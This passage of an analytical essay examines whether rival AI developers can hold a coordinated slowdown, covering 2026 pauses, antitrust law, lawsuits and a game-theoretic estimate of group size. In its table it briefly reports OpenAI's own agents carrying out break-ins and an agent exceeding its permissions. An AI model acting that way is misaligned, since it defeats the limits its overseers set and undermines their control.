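The delay looks smaller given METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company could make no progress for six weeks and still advance about 77% further in a year than at its previous pace. Amodei expects progress under his plan to "still seem fast".

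Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI, but the rise is weak evidence about what the delay costs. Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

Anthropic had been short of computing power in the third quarter, so delaying a training run may also have freed capacity for paying customers. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, one reader asks whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the pause refining those models. Another replies that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. A third expects Amodei to keep his word on safety until the last few months before superintelligence (AI far beyond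 human ability), because cheating earlier would lose trust for little gain. If so, a promise kept now is weak evidence about those final months, when it would matter most, as in a repeated game whose players know when the last round is near.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared the same day. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people and calls on developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

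OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to publish its perplexity results over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. Rivals could then follow its progress between releases. A shared measure would also reduce the risk that firms use mismatched triggers.

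A model's perplexity measures its capability, not its autonomy, so a developer could remove all the approval steps from its agents without changing the model's score. OpenAI's first threshold comes closer to measuring autonomy because it depends on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

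The developers had been trying to agree on something more definite. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and it discusses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Whose conduct the companies cite

A company whose restraint depends on its rivals holds back because they do, and starts again because they have. The table shows how many firms took each of the main steps of 2026 and the reason they gave.

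| Step | Firms | What each firm gave up | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | 1 | Part of a several-month lead | The model was too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI pauses training, twice | 1 | Weeks of training | Its own agents' break-ins |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 1 | A planned release | The agent exceeded its permissions |
| Anthropic delays its next model | 1 | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |
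| Endorsements of a slower pace | 4 | Nothing specific | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack |
| White House accord | 6 | The cost of audits and controls | Common safety standards |

None of these companies publicly cited a rival's restraint as its reason to hold back, or a rival's release as its reason to resume. OpenAI made its return to training depend on its own safeguards, and Anthropic will decide in January based on whether it is satisfied with its own progress. The closest any of them came to responding to a rival was Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators.

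Amodei gave an accident at OpenAI, a rival, as a main reason for slowing down. He had learned something about the danger from it, which made restraint more valuable to him whether or not other firms joined in. This kind of restraint does not need a threat of retaliation, and it could spread to any number of firms. It could also fade if a year passed without another serious accident.

OpenAI's complaint on 30 November comes closest to naming rivals as an obstacle. The company said that it often makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It asked for shared standards so that careful companies would not lose ground to others. A firm willing to cooperate but unable to see what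 others are doing would make the same complaint, and so would a firm that wants its rivals to bear the same costs.

The companies' silence about one another is weak evidence that they are not reacting to one another. Lawyers would probably discourage an executive from announcing that his company was waiting because a competitor was. But Anthropic said publicly in the summer that it would slow down if others did, so companies could discuss the subject.

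The table also shows that steps involving more firms required less of each one. Firms acting alone gave up months of a lead or whole releases, while all six signatories could accept audits. Barrett expected the same pattern in treaties, which can require a lot of a few members or a little of many. Here the pattern may partly reflect timing, since the joint steps are only a few months old and could become stricter.

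### Early cooperation or convenient caution

The commitments on evaluators are one reason for hope. Anthropic committed first, OpenAI promised the same within hours, the accord extended a looser version to six companies 17 days later, and by December it had deadlines. Small steps make sense for firms that do not trust one another. In the two-firm example at the start, a firm that holds back while its rival races earns 2 instead of 6. In a trial at a tenth of the scale, it would lose 0.4 instead of 4 and still learn whether the rival responds.

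But a firm that intends to race later also gives up little in a small trial, so passing it proves little. Only restraint that requires more sacrifice than such a firm would accept can distinguish it from a firm that intends to keep cooperating. The best candidates are the withholding of Mythos and the second OpenAI pause, but neither was part of an exchange between rivals.

Sceptics argue that the leading companies are asking for rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked to slow it. The American Conservative calls the plan an "AI cartel", because established companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers cannot. It also objects that METR has received funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at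 Anthropic.

Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 each came around the time of a product launch or financing event, though it cannot prove that anyone planned this. It also describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October. The bill would have let only the US Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

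*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of what Amodei now proposes but questions the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to draw competitors towards better practices by leading the field, but Mowshowitz argues that a company racing to the front also makes its competitors race. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

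Self-interest explains the calls for regulation better than it explains the training delay. A leader protecting its position would try to slow its rivals, but postponing its own next model gives them time to catch up. The sceptics therefore have to argue that the delay did the company little harm, which may be true if it was short of computing power.

Google's releases offer a partial test of the hopeful reading. If Anthropic were holding back only as long as its rivals did, four new Gemini models in five weeks would have given it a reason to cancel the delay. Twelve days after the last release, Anthropic confirmed the delay and said it might extend it. A company would do this if it had its own reasons to wait or lost little by waiting.

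## What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

Whatever their motives in 2026, the developers had a legal reason to act separately. Groups of rivals hold together better when they talk, make commitments, check on one another and punish cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would show a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are, so the steps that make a group's restraint more stable also make it easier to prosecute.

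In the model, antitrust law affects restraint by changing the firms' profits. Suppose that in the two-firm example joint restraint costs each firm an expected 2 a period in damages, fines and legal fees, while racing has no legal costs. R falls from 10 to 8, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.56 to 0.78. An expected cost of 4 would reduce R to A, and the firms could not sustain restraint however patient they were.

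### Void contracts and early confessions

If rivals could sign a valid contract, a court could punish cheating. In the same example, damages of 5 would wipe out the gain from cheating, so even the most impatient firm would keep the agreement. But American courts do not enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, and EU law makes them void.

Authorities also reward members who confess. In the United States, the first cartel member to report can escape criminal prosecution and reduce the damages it owes to customers. In the EU it can escape the fine, as Daimler did. Each member must therefore worry that another will confess first, and it has more to worry about in a larger group. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of confessing in any year, and a confession ends the restraint. In the price model, the condition becomes

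δ × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the largest group that can hold falls from ten firms to four, even before counting any fine.

This danger applies mainly to secret agreements. If companies announced a pause and let outsiders verify it, a member would have little to confess. The companies would have more to fear from private lawsuits, because successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases collect three times their loss, and each conspirator can be liable for the harm the whole group caused.

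### Two American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a company can slow down on its own without violating Section 1, even if its rivals separately decide to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that courts should dismiss a complaint that alleges parallel conduct and merely asserts a conspiracy.

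Firms can form an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could infer a conspiracy from how the distributors then acted, because each knew the others had received the same request.

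Once a plaintiff proves an agreement, courts condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Price fixing and limits on output are the standard examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise among rivals to stop training or releasing models looks like a limit on output, so a court might condemn it without considering whether the pause was wise.

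Even the rule of reason may not protect an agreement made for safety. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. Courts applying the rule of reason can therefore consider only how a restraint affects competition.

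This is a serious problem for developers, whose main argument is that competition itself has become dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, but the court would then have to count the kind of benefit that the engineers' case excluded. Developers would do better to argue that restraint prevents accidents that would drive customers away from agents altogether, since more sales are a benefit to competition.

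### When a limit serves something larger

Lawyers who defend joint safety work also rely on the ancillary-restraints doctrine, under which courts apply the rule of reason to a limit on competition if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, the seller of a bakery can promise the buyer not to open another across the street, because without that promise the business would be worth less and might not sell.

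Suppose three developers set up a laboratory to test one another's unreleased agents, and each agrees to withhold a model for 30 days while the tests run. The delay serves the testing, so the ancillary restraints doctrine might cover it. If they also promised not to train larger models for six months, that promise would do nothing for the testing, so it would probably count as a plain limit on output.

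The doctrine therefore favours short delays tied to a shared task over a general slowdown. It also gives the companies a reason to set up that task before agreeing to any delay, because a court would look at whether they had actually combined staff, computing power or data, and whether a smaller restriction would have been enough.

Congress has protected some joint work from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. A 2015 cybersecurity law goes further and exempts companies' exchange of threat information. Neither law helps much with restraint on autonomous agents. A developer that shares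 a software flaw reveals almost nothing about whether it has started using an unreleased model in its own research.

### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts those that meet four conditions. Firms judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and they must prove that it does if an authority or court disagrees.

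| Condition | How a joint limit on autonomy might fare |
|---|---|
| The agreement improves production, distribution or technical progress | Fewer accidents could count, but the firms would need evidence of the reduction |
| Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit | Customers lose a product they may want, so greater safety must make up for it |
| The restriction is indispensable | The firms must show why each could not hold back alone |
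| The firms do not eliminate competition | They would still have to compete on something important, such as price |

In 2023 the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Commission accepts that a firm may need an agreement because it would lose out by moving first, which is the problem in the two-firm table. Benefits to wider society can count in an agreement's favour if the people who gain substantially overlap with the customers who pay. The guidelines also allow a short suspension of competition if it does not affect how the firms compete afterwards.

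AI developers could not simply rely on this chapter. It covers aims such as cutting pollution, protecting human rights and improving animal welfare, and does not mention accidents caused by AI. The firms would also struggle to prove the benefit, because they would be claiming to have prevented a disaster that has never happened.

The guidelines offer an easier route for shared standards. Among other things, the standard must be open to all competitors, outsiders must be free to ignore it, and members must be free to exceed it. Members must also either have a combined market share of at most 20% or show that the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The leading developers would probably exceed that share. They would then have to show that making agents ask for approval does not significantly reduce the agents' quality, which customers who pay for autonomy would dispute.

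Even so, the European test is more favourable to a safety argument than the American one, because firms may present benefits that the engineers could not. Rivals who agree to withhold better technology without presenting such benefits risk a decision like the one the Commission made against the carmakers.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Subscribers brought the first test of these rules for AI on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Four named plaintiffs want to represent everyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to Huamani, they argue that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July and that most of it took place on 12 September, when Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay.

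The plaintiffs' account resembles *Interstate Circuit*, since one executive publicly invited his rivals to slow down and three of them agreed within hours. But the endorsements did not specify a speed. Amodei also asked the government for permission to coordinate, which suggests he thought the companies had not yet coordinated. The plaintiffs will have to show that the endorsements were a commitment and that their subscriptions became worse as a result.

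Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Such an objection would have little chance, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Rivals can therefore lobby together for a law requiring restraint that they could not safely agree on themselves.

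The early rulings concern who remains in the case. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the suit and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI split off, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

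On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and claim that the companies are endangering public health. If the groups won, the companies would be stopping because of a court order, which is not a conspiracy under antitrust law.

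### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

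Others had sought more than permission to talk. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that at one stage earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

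Antitrust officials of both parties were unenthusiastic. Speaking for himself, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called for deep suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because he thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, said that existing laws cover dangerous products and make no exception for AI.

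The current head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and a former head both thought an exemption unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, said that current law leaves room for coordination on safety and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran it under Biden, said that AI firms do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and reports that the department is considering new guidance.

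Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected an exemption outright. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants companies to be liable for damage caused by agents they design recklessly. Liability would also encourage restraint, because it would make racing less profitable regardless of what other companies did.

Woodward and Kanter were reassuring about safety cooperation, but that does not settle whether rivals may agree to slow down. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allowed companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this model does not necessarily extend to the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei may have made his request because he wanted to discuss pace and timing, while Lehane may have been confident because OpenAI and its rivals had discussed only threats and tests.

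Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but said they would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. But a letter or policy statement commits only the agency that issues it, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

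Informal approval from the White House would protect companies even less. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices were not immune just because officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The companies that signed the White House accord therefore could not rely on the president's signature if they agreed on release dates at their regular meetings.

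### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the United States | What would keep firms to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Low, unless public statements amount to an offer and its acceptance | Each firm's own reasons | No firm has to respond when a rival races |
| Common auditor | Moderate, and higher if one firm's failed test stops the others | Faster detection and a shared signal | The auditor can publish a breach but not punish it |
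| Exempted agreement | Low for the conduct it covers | Open talks, inspections and possibly a contract that courts enforce | Firms may refuse to join |
| Statutory duty | Very low | Government penalties for every firm under the law | Foreign developers and weak enforcement |

Separate policies are the safest legally because a developer can publish a policy and let evaluators check it without any agreement with a rival. AI developers have relied mainly on such policies so far. The legal risk rises when a policy depends on what rivals do. Anthropic's statement that it would pause if others verifiably did the same is closer to inviting rivals to agree than its training delay is.

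In the common-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each developer would sign a separate contract with the auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but notes that one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output. Under *Interstate Circuit*, a court may also be able to infer an agreement among the developers if each signed only because it knew the others were signing the same terms. An auditor that runs tests, publishes the results and leaves each developer to decide how to respond carries less legal risk. But it does less to hold the group together, since rivals learn of a breach sooner but have no agreed response.

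An exemption would let developers define autonomy together, investigate suspicious conduct and settle disputes, as the Sugar Institute did. By itself, it would not make cheating unprofitable. Some of the legal American export cartels may have lasted only because they did not restrain their members. Even with a federal exemption, the companies might still be liable under state law, unless Congress overrode it, and under European law, which applies to agreements that affect the EU market.

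A statutory duty removes most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law has not conspired with its competitors. It also binds developers that would have refused to join an agreement, perhaps including Meta. Regulators would still need to detect breaches, and the law might not apply to a Chinese developer that releases an open-weight model.

Congress may be slow to impose such a duty. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But senators normally need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump, who has rejected calls for more regulation, could veto a bill. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. A strict law in one large state could serve as a common rule if developers chose not to build a separate product for that state, but Congress could override it.

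## An estimate of how many AI developers could hold a restraint

Unless the law imposes restraint, each developer will compare what it earns by holding back with what it could earn by cheating. That comparison depends on the developer's patience, the detection of cheating, growth and the chance that the race ends. One formula can combine these factors to estimate the maximum number of firms that could sustain restraint. The estimate is only an illustration, because most of the inputs are guesses.

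### One formula for the harshest case

The formula assumes that a firm that cheats takes the whole market until its rivals respond, because restraint is hardest to sustain in that case.

How much next year's profit counts today depends on three yearly rates. The return that investors require is r, the growth of the market is g, and h is the chance that the race is decided, meaning that somebody gets so far ahead that the restraint is worth nothing to the rest. Together they give an adjusted discount factor:

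β = (1 − h)(1 + g)/(1 + r)

Ivaldi and colleagues use a factor like 1 − h for markets where a drastic innovation could drive the other firms out. They show that the factor is the same whether the innovation comes from a member of the group or an outsider. In their model, cheating doesn't change a firm's chance of making the breakthrough, so the prize for winning cancels out. An AI developer that cheated would probably improve its odds, which would make restraint harder to sustain than the model implies.

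Let V be the value today of the whole group's profit if restraint lasts. Each of the n firms then expects V/n. Profits in the first L years make up a share 1 − β^L of V, and later profits make up the remaining β^L. A firm that cheats collects everyone's profit for L years, until its rivals catch up, and afterward earns a fraction k of what it would have earned under restraint. Keeping to the restraint pays at least as well when

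V/n ≥ (1 − β^L)V + kβ^L(V/n)

Multiplying both sides by n/V and rearranging gives

n ≤ (1 − kβ^L)/(1 − β^L)

Suppose r is 15%, h is 30%, and both g and k are zero. Then β is 0.61, and the formula gives a maximum of eight firms for a three-month lag, four for six months and two for a year. With a six-month lag, raising k to 0.5 lowers the maximum from four firms to two. If k is 1, the maximum is one firm at any lag, so no group can sustain restraint.

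Here k is a fraction of the firm's own profit under restraint, whereas in the earlier calculation about customers won during a boom it was a share of the joint profit. The difference matters in large groups. A firm that cheats and keeps 10% of the joint profit has a k of 0.2 in a group of two, but a k of 1 in a group of ten, where 10% was its whole share under restraint.

### What values the inputs could take

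The discount rate is the easiest to estimate. The valuation expert Aswath Damodaran assumed a cost of capital of 9.74% for Anthropic, and 7.79% in his best case, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. The company's bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade, according to Damodaran's *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026). A developer that depends on private investors or is short of cash could easily face a higher rate. A range of 8% to 25% seems reasonable.

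No comparable figure exists for h. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that AI systems able to build their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but the company gave no probability. Even a reliable probability would not determine h, because rivals only a few months behind might soon build such systems too, in which case no developer would have won.

The best check on h is to work out how long a race each value implies. At 10% a year, the race would last ten years on average, and at 50% it would last two. The 30% used above implies a little over three years, with a 17% chance that the race is still undecided after five. Restraint depends on the h that executives believe in, which may differ between companies. A law that slowed AI's work on its own successors, such as the waiting period Amodei wants, would probably lower h for all of them.

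The detection lag depends on the kind of cheating. If a developer removes the approval steps from a product it already sells, its rivals can see the change. If their own models are as capable, they can remove their approval steps within weeks, so a lag of one month is plausible in this case.

A lead gained through secret research lasts longer, because rivals have to notice it and then catch up. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at 6 to 12 months, though this is an analyst's opinion rather than a measurement. If that is right, rivals would need at least six months to close half the gap, so a six-month lag would be optimistic for this kind of cheating, and a year or more is quite possible.

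Better monitoring would shorten only the time it takes to notice a breach. The auditors that signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire may not do even that, because their job is to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The value of k is the most uncertain of the four. It includes the ordinary profit from an open race as well as any profit from customers the cheat keeps. In the two-firm example at the start, each firm earns 6 in an open race and 10 under restraint, so k is 0.6 even for a cheat that keeps no advantage.

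Damodaran's profit margin forecasts give another rough estimate of k. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he expects margins of about 10% for sellers of cheap, often open-source models and close to 40% for sellers of premium models. If a race pushed a developer from the premium market into the cheap one without changing its sales, k would be about 0.25. Customer loyalty would raise k. PitchBook expects the costs of switching suppliers to outlast any technical lead, but Damodaran points out that nobody has fully tested whether business customers will stay. The public evidence also doesn't rule out a k of 1 or more, which would mean that an open race is at least as profitable as restraint.

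### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input at a time from the case above that allows four firms, where r is 15%, h is 30%, the lag is six months, and there is no growth or kept profit.

| Input | Value that helps restraint | Most firms | Value that hurts restraint | Most firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (r) | 8% | 5 | 25% | 3 |
| Yearly chance that the race is decided (h) | 10% | 8 | 50% | 2 |
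| Detection lag (L) | 1 month | 24 | 12 months | 2 |
| Profit kept afterward (k) | 0 | 4 | 1 | none |

The result depends most on the lag. Halving it roughly doubles the number of firms, and it is the input developers can influence most. The discount rate matters least, although it is the only input with a published estimate. Using Damodaran's 9.74% instead of 15% still gives four firms.

But k can undo everything a short lag achieves. The next table combines the two, with r and h unchanged.

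| Detection lag | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 months | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | none | none |

If every input takes its most favourable value from the first table, the limit is 66 firms. With a discount rate of 25%, an h of 50%, a lag of a year and a k of 0.5, not even two firms can sustain restraint. All of these values are defensible, so the formula does not give a single estimate. Phalippou (2026) makes the same complaint about valuations of Anthropic in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, writing that "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics".

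### Why growth makes the formula unreliable

With growth of 50% a year, a lag of a year and k at zero, the formula allows eleven firms instead of two. This figure is unreliable because β is then 0.91, and small changes in an input change the result greatly as β approaches 1. Growth of 40% would allow six firms and growth of 60% would allow 38. At 65%, β exceeds 1 and there is no limit. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, so recent growth is not a usable input.

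The formula also assumes that growth lasts as long as the race. If everyone knew when growth would stop, the limit would be two again, as in a flat market.

Growth and h are probably also linked, because rapid progress in AI attracts customers and brings a decisive lead closer. With 50% growth, raising h from 30% to 50% lowers the limit from eleven firms to two. Assuming zero growth is therefore crude, but safer than assuming 50%.

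### Comparison with the laboratory and the industry

The limit of four in the starting case matches the laboratory results only by coincidence. In the laboratory, silent pairs often colluded and silent groups of four rarely did. Keppo and colleagues told their language-model sellers to use a discount factor of 0.95, and with a lag of one round and k at zero the formula would allow 20 such sellers, but their groups were already struggling at five. Larger groups in the laboratory failed mostly because they could not reach an understanding, and the formula applies only once they have one. Its results are therefore upper limits, and firms that cannot talk will probably fall well short of them.

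The formula is more useful when solved for how quickly rivals would have to respond for a group of a given size to sustain the restraint. The table does this for the three counts of frontier developers given earlier.

| Developers holding back | Longest lag if k = 0 | Longest lag if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 5 | 5.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 10 | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |

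Three leaders could sustain a restraint even if they responded to a breach fairly slowly, at least if a race would wipe out most of their profit. Ten developers would need to detect a breach almost immediately and be ready to respond. A twelve-week review, like METR's at Anthropic, would be slightly too slow for ten firms, even if they could all respond on the day the report came out.

These lags suggest that three, and perhaps five, developers could hold back on product releases. For internal use of new models, where the lag may be a year, even three would be too many to sustain restraint.

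### What the formula leaves out

The developers do not have equal shares of the market. With k at zero, a firm keeps to the restraint only if its share of the joint profit is at least 1 − β^L, which is 22% for a lag of six months. A developer with a tenth of the market would cheat, even in a group of three. The limit is therefore four only if the four have nearly equal shares.

But a small developer may lack the computing power to take everyone's customers, which could change the answer completely. If a cheat can at most triple its own profit, the number of rivals drops out of the condition, and with a six-month lag a group of any size can hold the restraint as long as k is below about 0.44. Anthropic's shortage of capacity in 2026 makes such a limit realistic. But scarce capacity also protects the cheat from retaliation, which raises k.

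Outsiders make restraint harder to sustain. A breakthrough by an outsider has the same effect as one by a member, so their chance of catching up can be added to h. If outsiders need 12 months on average to catch up and their arrival makes the restraint worthless, a three-month lag allows three firms instead of eight, and a six-month lag allows none.

Misread signals similarly lower the starting limit, which falls from four firms to three if a false alarm has a 20% chance each year of ending the restraint for good. False alarms are likely where the terms are vague. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether "not upsetting your competitors" means only avoiding price cuts or also avoiding improvements in quality, and whether a Christmas promotion would break the spirit of an understanding. Developers would have the same trouble deciding whether a new feature that makes an agent slightly more independent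 breaks the restraint.

Concern for safety, by contrast, raises the limit. Suppose a developer's owners value a dollar earned by cheating at only 75 cents because cheating is dangerous. In the starting case, the limit rises from four firms to six. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and if so, its discount on profits from cheating could be larger. But the formula has to hold for each firm separately, so the limit rises only if every member shares this concern, and the developer least worried about safety determines how far.
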